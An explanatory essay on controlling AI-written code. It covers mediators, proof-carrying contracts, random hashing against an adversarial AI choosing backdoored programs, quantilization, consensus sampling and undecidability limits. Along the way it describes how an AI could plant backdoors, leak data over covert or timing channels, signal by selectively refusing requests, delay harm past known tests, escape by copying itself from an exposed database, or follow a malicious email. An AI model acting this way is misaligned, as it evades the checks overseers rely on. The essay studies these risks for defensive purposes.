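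The argument about repeated proofs is also somewhat weaker now. Anthropic's project with Theorem showed that AI can produce many proofs in weeks, so a new proof may require mostly computing time. This is clearest for simple properties such as never crashing. Deeper properties may still take much more work to prove again when the program changes.

The mediator has a weakness similar to proof's, because it enforces its specification exactly, including any mistakes. If the specification allowed writes to any block, the mediator would approve a write to block 200. Hu and colleagues do not claim that their trusted base is smaller than a verified program's, but their specification for a write is only ten lines long because it covers what the driver may do, not how it does it. People can make mistakes even in a short specification, but they can test this one thoroughly and keep it for years.

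The two methods also fail at different times. A failed proof stops a program before anyone depends on it, while a mediator may refuse an action in the middle of the job. That refusal prevents a wrong write but leaves the user without a working disk. Hu and colleagues accept that proofs could help here by making the driver's proposals usually correct.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) combines the approaches by requiring a proof for each action. A fixed program called the Airlock works out what the proof must show, checks the proof, and carries out the action only if the proof is valid. In the paper's example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a family's trip under a contract that limits spending to 2,000 euros, requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and lets the passport go only to the consulate. The agent can prove that booking a hotel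 rated 8 for 900 euros keeps to the contract. When a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, the Airlock doesn't have to recognise the email as an attack, because it refuses any action that has no valid proof.

This is more flexible than a fixed list of permitted actions, because the contract needs only a total budget, which the agent can divide among payments in any way. But the agent has to find a proof each time, and a safe action will not run if the agent can't prove it safe. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds even if the agent is hostile, provided the agent is isolated and its tool descriptions are accurate. If the description of the booking tool left out a fee, the agent could exceed the budget even though every proof was valid.

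### What confinement leaves open

Mediators and sandboxes usually depend on an operating system and hardware that they do not check. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade, until 2026, and let a program gain powers it was not supposed to have. An adversarial AI might search for such a flaw. Sandboxes and mediators can back each other up, but a flaw in the kernel beneath them may defeat both.

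A confined program can also leak information without doing anything forbidden. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks files and messages, the program could use the disk heavily to signal a 1 and lightly to signal a 0, and another program on the same computer could read the signal by measuring how fast the computer runs. Lampson called such routes *covert channels* and noted that a suitable code can get a message through as long as the effect is not zero.

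The system can hide these signals by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity, but this may use a lot of computing resources. Lampson suggests limiting how fast information can leak, which would use fewer. At one bit per second, a gigabyte would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than five minutes. The limit therefore protects large databases much better than passwords and keys. Hu and colleagues' guarantee does not cover timing channels, and L3M also excludes such side channels.

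A mediator cannot make a program do its job. A driver breaks no rule if it never proposes a command or always uses the slowest permitted option. Hu and colleagues suggest deadlines, limits on repeated attempts, or a fallback such as an older driver. People will at least notice a program that does not do its job. Lampson observed that poor work shows up as wrong results, whereas a leak usually leaves no evidence.

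The most serious gap is harm that uses only permitted actions. Eisenach and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to read a secret key and publish files to an approved website. It can copy the key into one of those files, and no token will stop it. One defence is to ensure that no process that reads private data can also send data out. Another gap is the text an agent writes for its user. If the user copies a harmful command from that text and runs it, the agent has acted through a person, much as the first writers on oracles feared.

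Limits can still cap the damage at a known amount. Suppose an unread invoice program can pay only approved suppliers, and no more than 10,000 a day in total. If one of those suppliers is a thief's accomplice and the company checks its accounts every 30 days, the thief can take at most 300,000 before a check. The company can calculate this without reading the program, and can reduce the figure by lowering the limit or checking more often. This works for money because small losses add up to a known total, but not for a permitted action that can do all its damage at once, such as opening the wrong valve in a chemical plant.

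## What if the AI picks a harmful program among those that pass?

A spending limit caps how much a harmful invoice program can steal, but people would rather not run the program at all. Checks alone may not keep such a program from running, because almost any specification allows an enormous number of programs, and an adversarial AI can search them for one that passes every check and also does harm.

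People have exploited the freedom to choose among equally acceptable options before. NIST, the US standards agency, standardised a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) recounts that the National Security Agency had deliberately put a backdoor in it. The generator relies on two published constants. Many pairs would serve users equally well, but someone who constructs the pair in a certain way can predict the generator's output, and the constants look the same either way. Choosing the constants by public lottery would have removed this opportunity, because a randomly drawn pair almost certainly has no backdoor that anyone can use.

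Simon Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024) extends this idea to anything an oracle might produce. The method randomly rules out most of the acceptable answers before the AI chooses one.

### Letting chance remove most of the options

Fischer assumes that the oracle is good at finding acceptable answers but may choose among them for reasons of its own. Let S be the set of programs that pass every check, and D the set of dangerous programs within S. The procedure has three steps:

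1. People choose a number m and draw a random hash function, a rule that turns the text of any program into a number from 0 to m − 1.
2. They ask the AI for a program that passes the checks and has a hash of 0.
3. A computer confirms both conditions before anyone runs the program.

Each program has a one-in-m chance of surviving the draw. The AI has to know the hash function to do its job, but this knowledge doesn't help it, because the draw has already determined which dangerous programs survive.

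The method fails if a dangerous program survives. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (mathematicians call this the union bound). Each of the |D| dangerous programs survives with probability 1/m, so

P(some dangerous program survives) ≤ |D|/m

The method is also useless if no acceptable program survives. Let N be the number that do. Its average is μ = |S|/m. Fischer uses hash functions whose values for any two programs are independent, which means that the variances of the individual draws add up:

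Var(N) = |S| · (1/m) · (1 − 1/m) < μ

By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a quantity lands at least a distance d from its average is at most its variance divided by d². For N to be 0, it has to land a distance μ from its average, so

P(N = 0) ≤ Var(N)/μ² < 1/μ = m/|S|

Suppose there are 10¹² acceptable programs, of which 10³ are dangerous, and people choose m = 10⁷. About 100,000 acceptable programs survive, and the chance that none survives is at most one in 100,000. The AI can pick any survivor for any reason, because the chance that even one of them is dangerous is at most one in 10,000. Neither bound depends on the AI's intelligence or goals.

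### How rare does harm have to be?

Now suppose 10⁹ of the acceptable programs, or one in a thousand, are dangerous. With the same m, about 100 of them remain, and an adversarial AI needs only one. People can raise m, but this also removes acceptable programs.

| Dangerous programs out of 10¹² | m | Dangerous survivors, on average | Acceptable survivors, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁷ | 0.0001 | 100,000 |
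| 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 100 | 100,000 |
| 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.03 | 33 |
| 5 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 17 | 33 |

The product of the two bounds is |D|/|S| for every value of m, so both can be below 1% only if fewer than one in 10,000 acceptable programs are dangerous. In the table's last row, half of the programs are dangerous, and no value of m helps because even a program drawn at random would be dangerous half the time.

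Fischer expects dangerous programs to be rare, because an output has to be highly optimised to serve a hidden goal, and few outputs are. One commenter worried about a backdoor that works only when a particular piece of valid code combines with a subtle compiler bug and a timing flaw in the hardware. Fischer replied that such backdoors should be very rare among valid implementations. That seems right, because most ways of writing the code would not trigger both flaws.

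In a comment on Fischer's post, Gwern objected that harmful solutions are often common among those that pass. Computer systems are insecure by default, and one omission is enough to leave them open to attack. In Gwern's example, an oracle that need not have any hidden motive writes a plan for curing cancer. The plan runs on rented computers and stores its results in a MongoDB database. People study dozens of versions and find nothing suspicious. But the plan never tells anyone to change the default password, so strangers find the database within hours and copy the oracle itself out of the backups.

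Recent tests support Gwern's view of how common such omissions are. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and described what the code should do without mentioning security. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced working code for 89.1% of the tasks but working, secure code for only 24.7%, so 72% of its working programs were insecure. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code reduced this to 47%. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a much lower rate. On 48 other tasks, Claude Code running the model Sonnet 5.5 wrote working code in 94.2% of attempts and working, secure code in 86.7%, so about 8% of its working programs were insecure. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference, because Wu and colleagues chose tasks where programmers had already made a security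 mistake.

These rates describe how often current AIs write programs with vulnerabilities, which isn't the same as the share of all possible acceptable programs that have them. Many vulnerabilities never lead to serious harm. But even 8% is hundreds of times higher than one in 10,000.

Fischer largely accepted the distinction between planted harm and harm by omission, but said that removing the planted kind is still extremely useful. Without deliberate selection, people no longer face a superintelligent adversary inside their own software and only have to defend against human attackers and accidents, which Fischer considers much easier. In the cancer example, they could keep the oracle's computer off the internet and run the plan on a different machine. Gwern answered that people had connected language models to the internet anyway, and Fischer agreed that the method doesn't solve that problem.

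They also discussed how much harm an AI could do with a small amount of choice. Gwern imagined an AI that can make only one yes-or-no decision unnoticed and uses it to pick the less secure of two respectable databases every time. Another commenter pointed out that Fischer's method gives the AI less power than this. If two programs survive the random draw, the AI can only choose between them as complete programs, and both may well use the same database. The choice adds more risk when harmful programs are common. If half of all acceptable programs are harmful, the AI will have at least one harmful program to pick 75% of the time, whereas a single random program would be harmful 50% of the time. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the choice raises the risk only from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

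So the method has to be combined with others. Adding security requirements to the specification removes insecure programs from S, and confining the program makes many of the remaining flaws harmless. If these measures make dangerous programs rare enough, the random draw can guard against the remaining planted backdoors.

### Choosing m

The method requires m to be far above the number of dangerous programs and far below the number of acceptable ones, but people know neither number. Fischer has no concrete way to choose m but thinks it should be feasible. A plan to take over the world is so hard to devise that the two numbers should differ by many orders of magnitude, which leaves a wide range of values for m. People might estimate the number of acceptable programs from similar, easier problems whose solutions they already know.

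Meaningless variation makes this harder for programs. If the AI can add a ten-digit comment to a harmful program, it has 10¹⁰ versions of that program, and with m = 10⁷ about 1,000 of them will have a hash of 0. The bounds are still correct, because each version counts as a separate dangerous program, but m is now far too small.

A partial remedy is to convert every program to a *canonical form*, a single standard way of writing it, before calculating the hash. A tool would strip comments, standardise the layout and rename variables in order of appearance. For a program with ten variables, renaming alone removes about 3.6 million ways of assigning the same ten names. The AI could still vary the program by adding instructions that have no effect or by reordering steps, unless the tool recognises those changes too.

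The better the canonical form works, the harder the AI has to work to find a program that survives. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026), which uses cryptographic hashes to set hard search problems, explains that these hashes give no clue where to look, so the searcher has to try candidates one by one. At m = 10⁷, the AI would have to try about ten million different acceptable programs to find a survivor. If it could write one per second on each of 1,000 machines, this would take under three hours, but at m = 3 × 10¹⁰ it would take almost a year. Fischer's method also works with simpler hash functions, which may allow shortcuts.

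For an AI of limited ability, Fischer suggests that a smaller m might be enough, because a few dangerous programs could survive as long as the AI can't find them. This works only if harmful survivors are harder to find than harmless ones, an assumption Fischer has not explored in detail. The assumption is doubtful for software, because an AI that can write an acceptable program may be able to add a simple backdoor with little extra effort.

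### An AI that refuses to answer

If the AI returns nothing, people can't tell whether it failed to find a program or is holding one back. Fischer warns that the natural response, lowering m and asking again, could be very dangerous. In the example with 10³ dangerous programs, an AI that returns nothing until people have lowered m to 100 will have about ten dangerous programs to choose from.

Fischer proposes asking several different oracles and comparing their results. If one oracle reports that no program exists and another finds a program, people can discard or retrain the first. This fails if all sufficiently capable oracles independently decide to stay silent on the same questions. People could also commit to the smallest acceptable m before asking, and give up on the request if no oracle finds an answer. Oracles then couldn't lower m by staying silent, but people would sometimes abandon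 a request that an honest AI could have met.

Even with a fixed m, the AI can send a message by choosing which requests to answer and which to refuse. Each request carries at most one bit this way, so 8,000 requests could carry a kilobyte.

### Quantilization

As m approaches the number of acceptable programs, about one program survives on average, so the AI has almost no choice. The result is close to a random draw from all the acceptable programs. Fischer points out that this approximates a *quantilizer*, a design Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation.

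A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, each weighted by how likely the person is to take it. It ranks these actions by expected usefulness, then picks one at random from the top few percent instead of taking the best, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. A team could approximate this for software by drawing 1,000 programs from a model that imitates trusted programmers, scoring them all, and picking one at random from the best 100.

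The safety bound follows from how much more likely the selection can make any one program. If the quantilizer picks from the top fraction q, and the base distribution gives a program probability B(x), then the quantilizer picks it with probability

P(x) ≤ B(x)/q

Summed over all harmful programs, the probability of harm is at most 1/q times what it is under the base distribution. If the trusted programmers' code contains a backdoor one time in a million, picking from the top tenth raises that chance to at most one in 100,000. Always choosing the highest-scoring program has no such limit, because a backdoored program with the best score would be chosen every time.

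The usefulness of the bound depends on the base distribution. In its simplest form, Fischer's method treats every possible text as equally likely. If only one text in 10³⁰ is an acceptable program, the general bound would allow harm to be 10³⁰ times as likely as in random text, which is too weak to be reassuring. A base distribution that imitates programmers gives a more useful bound, but it also reproduces their ordinary security mistakes. For such a distribution, Fischer suggests adjusting the draw so that more likely programs have a better chance of surviving.

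MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices, which is a problem for software built from parts. If a quantilizer picks each of 20 modules separately from the top tenth, a particular combination could be up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Modules that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Fischer's draw has the same weakness if people apply it to one module at a time, so they should apply it to the complete program.

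The online entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but researchers have tested a related method on AI models that control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes scoring 75 candidate actions and choosing one at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen, so that one overestimated score can't decide the choice. Unguided, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely, and most settings of the method raised that by about 8 or 9 percentage points. Making the choice too random lost most of the gain, and no setting was best on both measures for every type of scoring error. The paper calls the method a modest mitigation. It tested the method against errors in the scores, which are easier to handle than an AI that deliberately supplies bad candidates.

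### Smaller and simpler programs

Limiting the program's size is an easier way to narrow the AI's choice. If a task takes about 900 characters and a backdoor takes another 200, a limit of 1,000 excludes the backdoor. But someone has to know roughly how short a solution without a backdoor can be, because if the AI can do the task in 700 characters, a backdoor will also fit within the limit.

A stricter rule would accept only the shortest program that passes, which would leave the AI no choice unless several tie for shortest. People usually can't confirm that a program is the shortest, though they could let other AIs compete to find a shorter one.

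Security checks also make programs longer, so these rules can make harm by omission worse. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the model Kimi-K3 rewrote a service that imports YAML files. It used the YAML library's default loader, which lets a file specify what kinds of object the program creates, and an attacker can abuse this. The code passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed every test. The safe version takes slightly more code, so a contest for the shortest program would favour the vulnerable one unless the specification ruled it out.

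Even without such omissions, the smallest program may not be safe if it pursues goals of its own. In *Open question*, Paul Christiano asks whether this can happen. Someone searching for a program that predicts well might find one that does so only to get selected, and that later gives false predictions for its own benefit. Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that if the most compact way to do some tasks is to search for good plans, one can construct a task whose smallest solution is deceptive, despite any extra machinery its goals require. The argument shows that small size doesn't guarantee safety, but it has little bearing on a program that only adds up invoices.

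### Choosing among several AIs

A team can also ask several AIs for a program and pick one of the programs at random. If one of three AIs is adversarial, the team has a one-in-three chance of running its program. Kalai and colleagues reduce that risk by also using the probability that each AI assigns to each program.

Their method, consensus sampling, takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round it picks a model at random, gets an answer y from it, and asks all k models how likely they were to write y. It accepts the answer with probability

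(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If the method has accepted nothing after R rounds, it returns no answer. Suppose there are three models and s is 2. One model is adversarial and writes a certain backdoored program half the time, while each of the other two writes it one time in a billion. The method then accepts that program with a probability of about six in a billion. If all three models were equally likely to write a program, the method would always accept it.

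In any round, the chance of returning a particular answer is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, which can't exceed the average among the safe models. Over R rounds, the risk of a harmful answer is therefore at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. This holds even when nobody could detect the harm by inspecting the answer.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on AI-generated images from three sources, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did in 30 attempts. It returned nothing 37% of the time with one round and always returned an image with four. The test was deliberately easy, because the other two sources were the same model and so assigned each image the same probability.

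Programs are much harder for this method, because two honest models rarely write the same long text. If the overlap shrank by 1% with every word, it would be about 10⁻²² after 5,000 words, and the method would almost never return anything. Kalai and colleagues suggest steering the models towards a shared standard, for example by having a small trusted model write the final answer using short hints from the larger ones. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method so that it tracks which models' answers it keeps rejecting and excludes models it identifies as unsafe.

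Agreement also doesn't protect against a mistake that most models make. In Wu and colleagues' tests, all six models wrote working, secure code for only 19 of the 450 tasks, and none did for 252. Asking the same model again may not help either. In the 48-task test, Claude Code failed to write a secure solution for six tasks in any of five separate sessions.

Models may also share flaws because they work from the same existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects but varied whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure solutions was about 35 percentage points lower when that code was insecure. In 76.5% of the cases where agents explained a vulnerable choice, they said they had followed other code in the project.

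Consensus sampling has the same weakness as majority voting when most of the models make the same mistake. If two of three models usually leave out a security check, consensus sampling will probably reject a program that includes one. Requiring the check in the specification avoids this problem, because programs without it no longer pass.

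## What can no check guarantee?

Adding a requirement to the specification helps only if there is a way to check whether a program meets it. For most requirements about behaviour, no method can do this for every program. Mathematicians proved this long before AI wrote software.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice published the main result in 1953. It concerns what a program does, as opposed to what its text looks like. "Deletes the customer file at some point" is a property of behaviour, while "is under 1,000 lines long" is a property of the text. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that for any non-trivial property of behaviour, no algorithm can correctly answer yes or no for every program. (Strictly, Rice's theorem covers the results a program computes, but the same proof works for effects such as deleting a file.)

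The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way.

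Now suppose someone has a perfect detector for programs that delete the customer file. Take any program A and write a new program T:

```
T:
    run A with its effects switched off
    delete the customer file
```

If A stops, T deletes the file, but if A runs forever, T never reaches its second line. Applying the detector to T would reveal whether A stops. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every A, so the perfect detector cannot exist. The same proof works for a different property if we replace the deletion with a program that differs on that property from one that silently runs forever.

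### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this argument to superintelligent AI. They considered a control program that lets an AI run if and only if doing so would not harm humans, which requires predicting harm. If the second line of T harms people instead of deleting a file, the same reasoning shows that no algorithm can predict harm for every program and input. They also assumed that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and concluded that containing one is "incomputable".

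The conclusion depends heavily on "if and only if", which requires the control to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. The theorem doesn't rule out a control that stops everything, which would never let a harmful program through. It also doesn't rule out one that allows only programs it can prove harmless, which is equally safe and more useful.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, adds that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can also write programs that are easier to verify, and could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subprograms. Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected such restrictions, arguing that a superintelligence would take the state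 of the world as its input and that problems such as epidemics and poverty are too broad for existing verification methods.

CSER's reply works well for a code-writing AI, whoever is right about superintelligence. The people who run the AI's programs can require each one to come with a proof or be written in a restricted language, and reject everything else, even if some of the rejected programs are harmless. They can do this without predicting what the AI itself will do.

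Kang and Kim (2026) draw the same distinction between judging every program and proving one program safe in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. (Logicians call a claim about every case Π₁ and a claim that some case exists Σ₁.) *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states the pessimistic view more broadly, claiming that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all inputs for an AI capable of general computation. This is true of a verifier that must judge every such AI, but the seL4 kernel proof covers all inputs to one complicated system.

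*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems out of operations already proved aligned, and requiring every run to stop. This works only if the proved property still holds when the operations are combined. "Never writes outside its memory" still holds, because a sequence of steps that each stay inside the memory also stays inside it. "Harmless" often doesn't, since a module that reads the customer file and a module that sends email can each be harmless alone but leak customer data when combined.

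### What a cautious checker rejects

A checker that accepts only what it can prove safe will reject some safe programs. Here is one:

```
if n*n + n is odd:
    delete the customer file
```

For any whole number n, n² + n is even, because it equals n(n + 1) and one of two neighbouring whole numbers is always even. The deletion therefore never happens. A simple checker that refuses any program with a delete instruction would still reject this program, while a checker that accepts proofs could let it through. The rejection does almost no harm, because the AI can leave the two lines out.

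*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that no checker can currently approve. The program goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture is still unproved. A cautious checker therefore has to reject the program, even if the safe would never open.

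Even if Goldbach's conjecture were proved, any checker that never approves an unsafe program would still fail to approve some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one for any such checker. The program searches for evidence that would make the checker approve it, and opens the safe if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the checker would have approved an unsafe program. The checker never does that, so no such evidence exists, the search never ends and the safe stays shut. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each program was less than 1,000 characters longer than its checker. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) similarly finds that any fixed verifier fails to certify some compliant cases above a certain level of complexity.

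Few people would want to run these programs, so rejecting them matters little. It matters more when the checker rejects useful programs that are safe for reasons it can't verify. The Linux kernel, for example, rejected thousands of such programs until they came with proofs.

The theoretical limit may rarely prevent checks from catching ordinary accidents. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but running them for 128 steps missed none. However, random programs are a poor substitute for real software, and an adversarial AI could delay the harm until after any test whose length it knew.

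Real computers have limited memory, so in principle a checker could examine every state a program can reach. Kang and Kim point out that nobody can do this in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible states. A checker can also find out what a program does within a time limit by running it in isolation until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this on every program. A program can run the checker on its own text and, if the prediction arrives well before the limit, do the opposite.

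### Rules that a monitor can enforce

A mediator can block a forbidden step when a program attempts it, so it doesn't need to predict what the program will do. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules such a mediator can enforce. The mediator's decisions can depend on what the program has done so far, but not on what the program will do next or would have done with different inputs.

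Such a monitor can therefore enforce only *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens. Every violation of a safety property occurs at an identifiable point, and the monitor can stop the program just before it. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Its violation has no identifiable point, because the good thing could still happen later.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping the program? |
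|---|---|
| Never send a message after reading a file | Yes, by stopping the program before it sends |
| Never pump more than 5 units in an hour | Yes, by stopping the program before the excess dose |
| Eventually answer every request | No, because an answer could still come |
| Answer every request within ten seconds | No, because the monitor can't stop the clock |
| Reveal nothing about anyone's salary | No, because this depends on other possible runs |

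Enforcing the rule about messages requires remembering only whether the program has read a file yet. The ten-second rule is a safety property because the violation happens at a definite moment, but stopping a slow program doesn't produce an answer. In another of Schneider's examples, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver.

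Basin (2012) describes later monitors that can also insert or suppress actions. Such a monitor could send a standard reply when a program is late, but it could send a better one only if it had the right answer.

### Secrets and pairs of runs

Suppose two programs each read an employee's salary. The first always prints 1, and the second prints 1 if the salary is above 50,000 and 0 otherwise. If the salary is 60,000, both print 1, so that output alone doesn't show that only the second program reveals information about the salary. Someone can see the difference only by comparing these runs with runs on a salary of 50,000 or less.

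*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of rules that apply to a program's whole set of possible runs. A typical secrecy rule says that changing only the secret inputs must not change the output outsiders see. A monitor can't enforce exactly this rule by watching one run. It can enforce a stricter one, such as sending no messages after reading a salary file, but that would also block harmless messages.

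A proof can sometimes establish the exact rule. Engineers imagine running two copies of the program with the same public inputs but different secrets, and look for an invariant that implies their outputs are equal. Clarkson and Schneider show that invariants can prove a large class of these rules, those for which a fixed number of runs is always enough to expose a violation.

Refinement, the method that Klein and colleagues used for seL4, can also fail to preserve secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a model that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing. A program that always outputs the secret does only what the model allows, but it leaks the secret. If a specification leaves open which of several waiting tasks runs first, an adversarial AI could write a program that uses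 the order to send a message. Engineers therefore have to prove secrecy for the finished program or use a form of refinement that preserves it.

### From the program to the patient

Suppose an AI writes the controller for an insulin pump, and the pump must never deliver more than 5 units in any hour. To prove this, engineers need a model of the device. In a model where each pulse of the motor delivers 0.1 units, they have to prove that the program never sends more than 50 pulses in any hour. This is a statement about code, and an invariant on the number of recent pulses could establish it.

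If a worn part makes each pulse deliver 0.13 units, 50 pulses deliver 6.5 units. The proof is still valid, but the pump breaks the rule. Kang and Kim explain that a proof about a model applies to the real system only if the model covers everything the system can do. Further proofs about the model can't establish that, so someone has to compare the model with the device, for example by measuring the output of many pumps.

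Proving that "the patient is not harmed" requires much more. Engineers would need a definition of harm and a model of how this person's body responds to insulin, food and exercise. A dose of 5 units might suit someone who has just eaten but endanger someone who has skipped a meal. A pump that delivers nothing also obeys the limit, but it could kill a patient who depends on it.

Kang and Kim mention "guaranteed safe AI", a research programme that tries to extend proof this far. Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues set it out in a 2024 paper, *Towards guaranteed safe AI*. It has three components:

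- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof that others can check.

The guarantee can be a probability. For the pump, it might be that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar is below one in a million per year, if the model of the patient is right.

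The main dispute is over whether anyone can build good enough world models. Tegmark and Omohundro, who both contributed to the 2024 paper, had argued in their own paper that people can model physical, digital and even social systems precisely. Their argument is most convincing for digital systems, which people design to follow exact rules. A model of a hospital or a market can leave out something important, and even a perfect model needs accurate information about the current situation. An AI that searches for plans that look safe in the model may find some that look safe only because the model is wrong. This resembles gaming a test, except that the mistake may not come to light until the AI carries out the plan.

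One reply is that a model doesn't have to be exact if its errors are on the safe side. Suppose measurements show that a pulse delivers between 0.08 and 0.13 units. Engineers can then limit the program to 38 pulses an hour, which deliver at most 4.94 units on any pump in that range. But a weak pump could then deliver at most 3.04 units an hour, which might be too little for some patients. For complicated systems, the range needed for safety may be so wide that engineers can't use it to prove anything useful.

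Another reply is to start with settings that are easier to model, or to simplify them on purpose. A closed warehouse where robots follow marked tracks is far more predictable than a street. Supporters can also point out that people who rely on tests make assumptions about the world too, usually without writing them down. When the model is explicit, critics can look for false assumptions in it. These replies make a good case for guarantees in limited settings, but they don't show that anyone could model a whole society well enough to guarantee that an AI acting freely in it is safe.

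By 2026, verification has progressed much faster for software than for the world around it. The proofs about Signal's library and the 123 open-source libraries rely on models of processors. Manufacturers build processors to follow a written description, but nobody has a comparable description of a patient. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes having agents learn formally analysable models of the world and correct them as they gain experience. It cites work on learning models with a measurable error, but presents the combined system as a vision for future research. A model's measured error may also be a poor guide once conditions change.

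### Software that contains a learned model

The behaviour of some software depends on data as well as code. A short training program might read a million medical images and produce a neural network that looks for tumours. Engineers could prove that the training program reads only approved files and updates the network by the stated formula. They would still know very little about which tumours the network will miss, because that depends on the training images.

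A program can also send questions to a model on another company's computers. If that company replaces the model, the program's behaviour changes even though its code stays the same. A proof that relied on the old model's answers would no longer apply.

A network that performs a fixed number of calculations always stops, and a computer could in principle try every input, so Rice's theorem is not the main obstacle here. But there are usually too many inputs to try in practice. Even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible versions. Verification tools can prove narrower statements about some networks, for example that no slight change in brightness alters the result for a particular image. They cannot prove that a network "finds every tumour", because nobody has formally defined what a tumour looks like.

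Tegmark and Omohundro suggest extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code, which engineers could then verify. They expect AI to automate much of this work. The plan works only if the resulting code is short and regular enough to prove things about, which may be possible for an arithmetic procedure but not for recognising faces.

Engineers can also leave the network as it is and put ordinary code around it. In the pump, a learned model might suggest each dose, and a few lines of code would reduce any dose that would take the hourly total above 5 units. As with the agent framework that Moon and Varshney verified, the limit would hold whatever the model suggests, even after retraining. But a patient who needs 1 unit could still receive 5, and evidence that this won't happen has to come from trials on patients like the ones who will use the pump.

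## Which code must people still understand, and who may change the rules?

Someone should read the few lines of code that cap an insulin pump's dose, because a patient's life may depend on them. Reading the code that draws the pump's menus is much less important. Developers disagree about how much software people can safely leave unread, especially where its mistakes would be hard to notice.

### From reading code to maintaining checks

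Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published a series of steps by which a team can hand more of its programming to AI. In the later steps, people stop reviewing code and maintain the specifications and background information that the AI works from. When something goes wrong at the third step, the team asks what information the model lacked and supplies it for next time, rather than asking whether anyone read the code. Cherny puts Anthropic at the third step and his own work at the fourth. To advance, a team has to give Claude ways to check its own work from start to finish, and Cherny warns teams to make sure they can trust this process first.

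The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *388个PR全部AI操刀，180个已合并* (2026) that Cherny had Claude maintain Anthropic's apps for several weeks as a trial. Claude looked for crashes, unreliable tests and duplicated code, and opened 388 pull requests. People merged 180 of them.

One of Claude's tasks was to delete code that never runs. If analysis showed that nothing could reach a piece of code, Claude deleted it. If the code only looked unused, Claude first made the program log any use of it, then waited a day. This check is sensible, takes little effort, and is probably more reliable than a tired person's opinion. But a day is too short for a routine that runs at the end of each month, and someone who knew what the routine was for would wait longer.

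People have stopped reading code before. Ferris and Bonilla point out that programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand. After FORTRAN, an early programming language, automated much of that work in the 1950s, programmers came to rely on test suites and proofs about compilers instead of inspecting every instruction. Ferris and Bonilla say the comparison is limited because a compiler doesn't have to guess what its user wants, and a coding agent may be able to change its own tests.

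### Mistakes that iteration doesn't reveal

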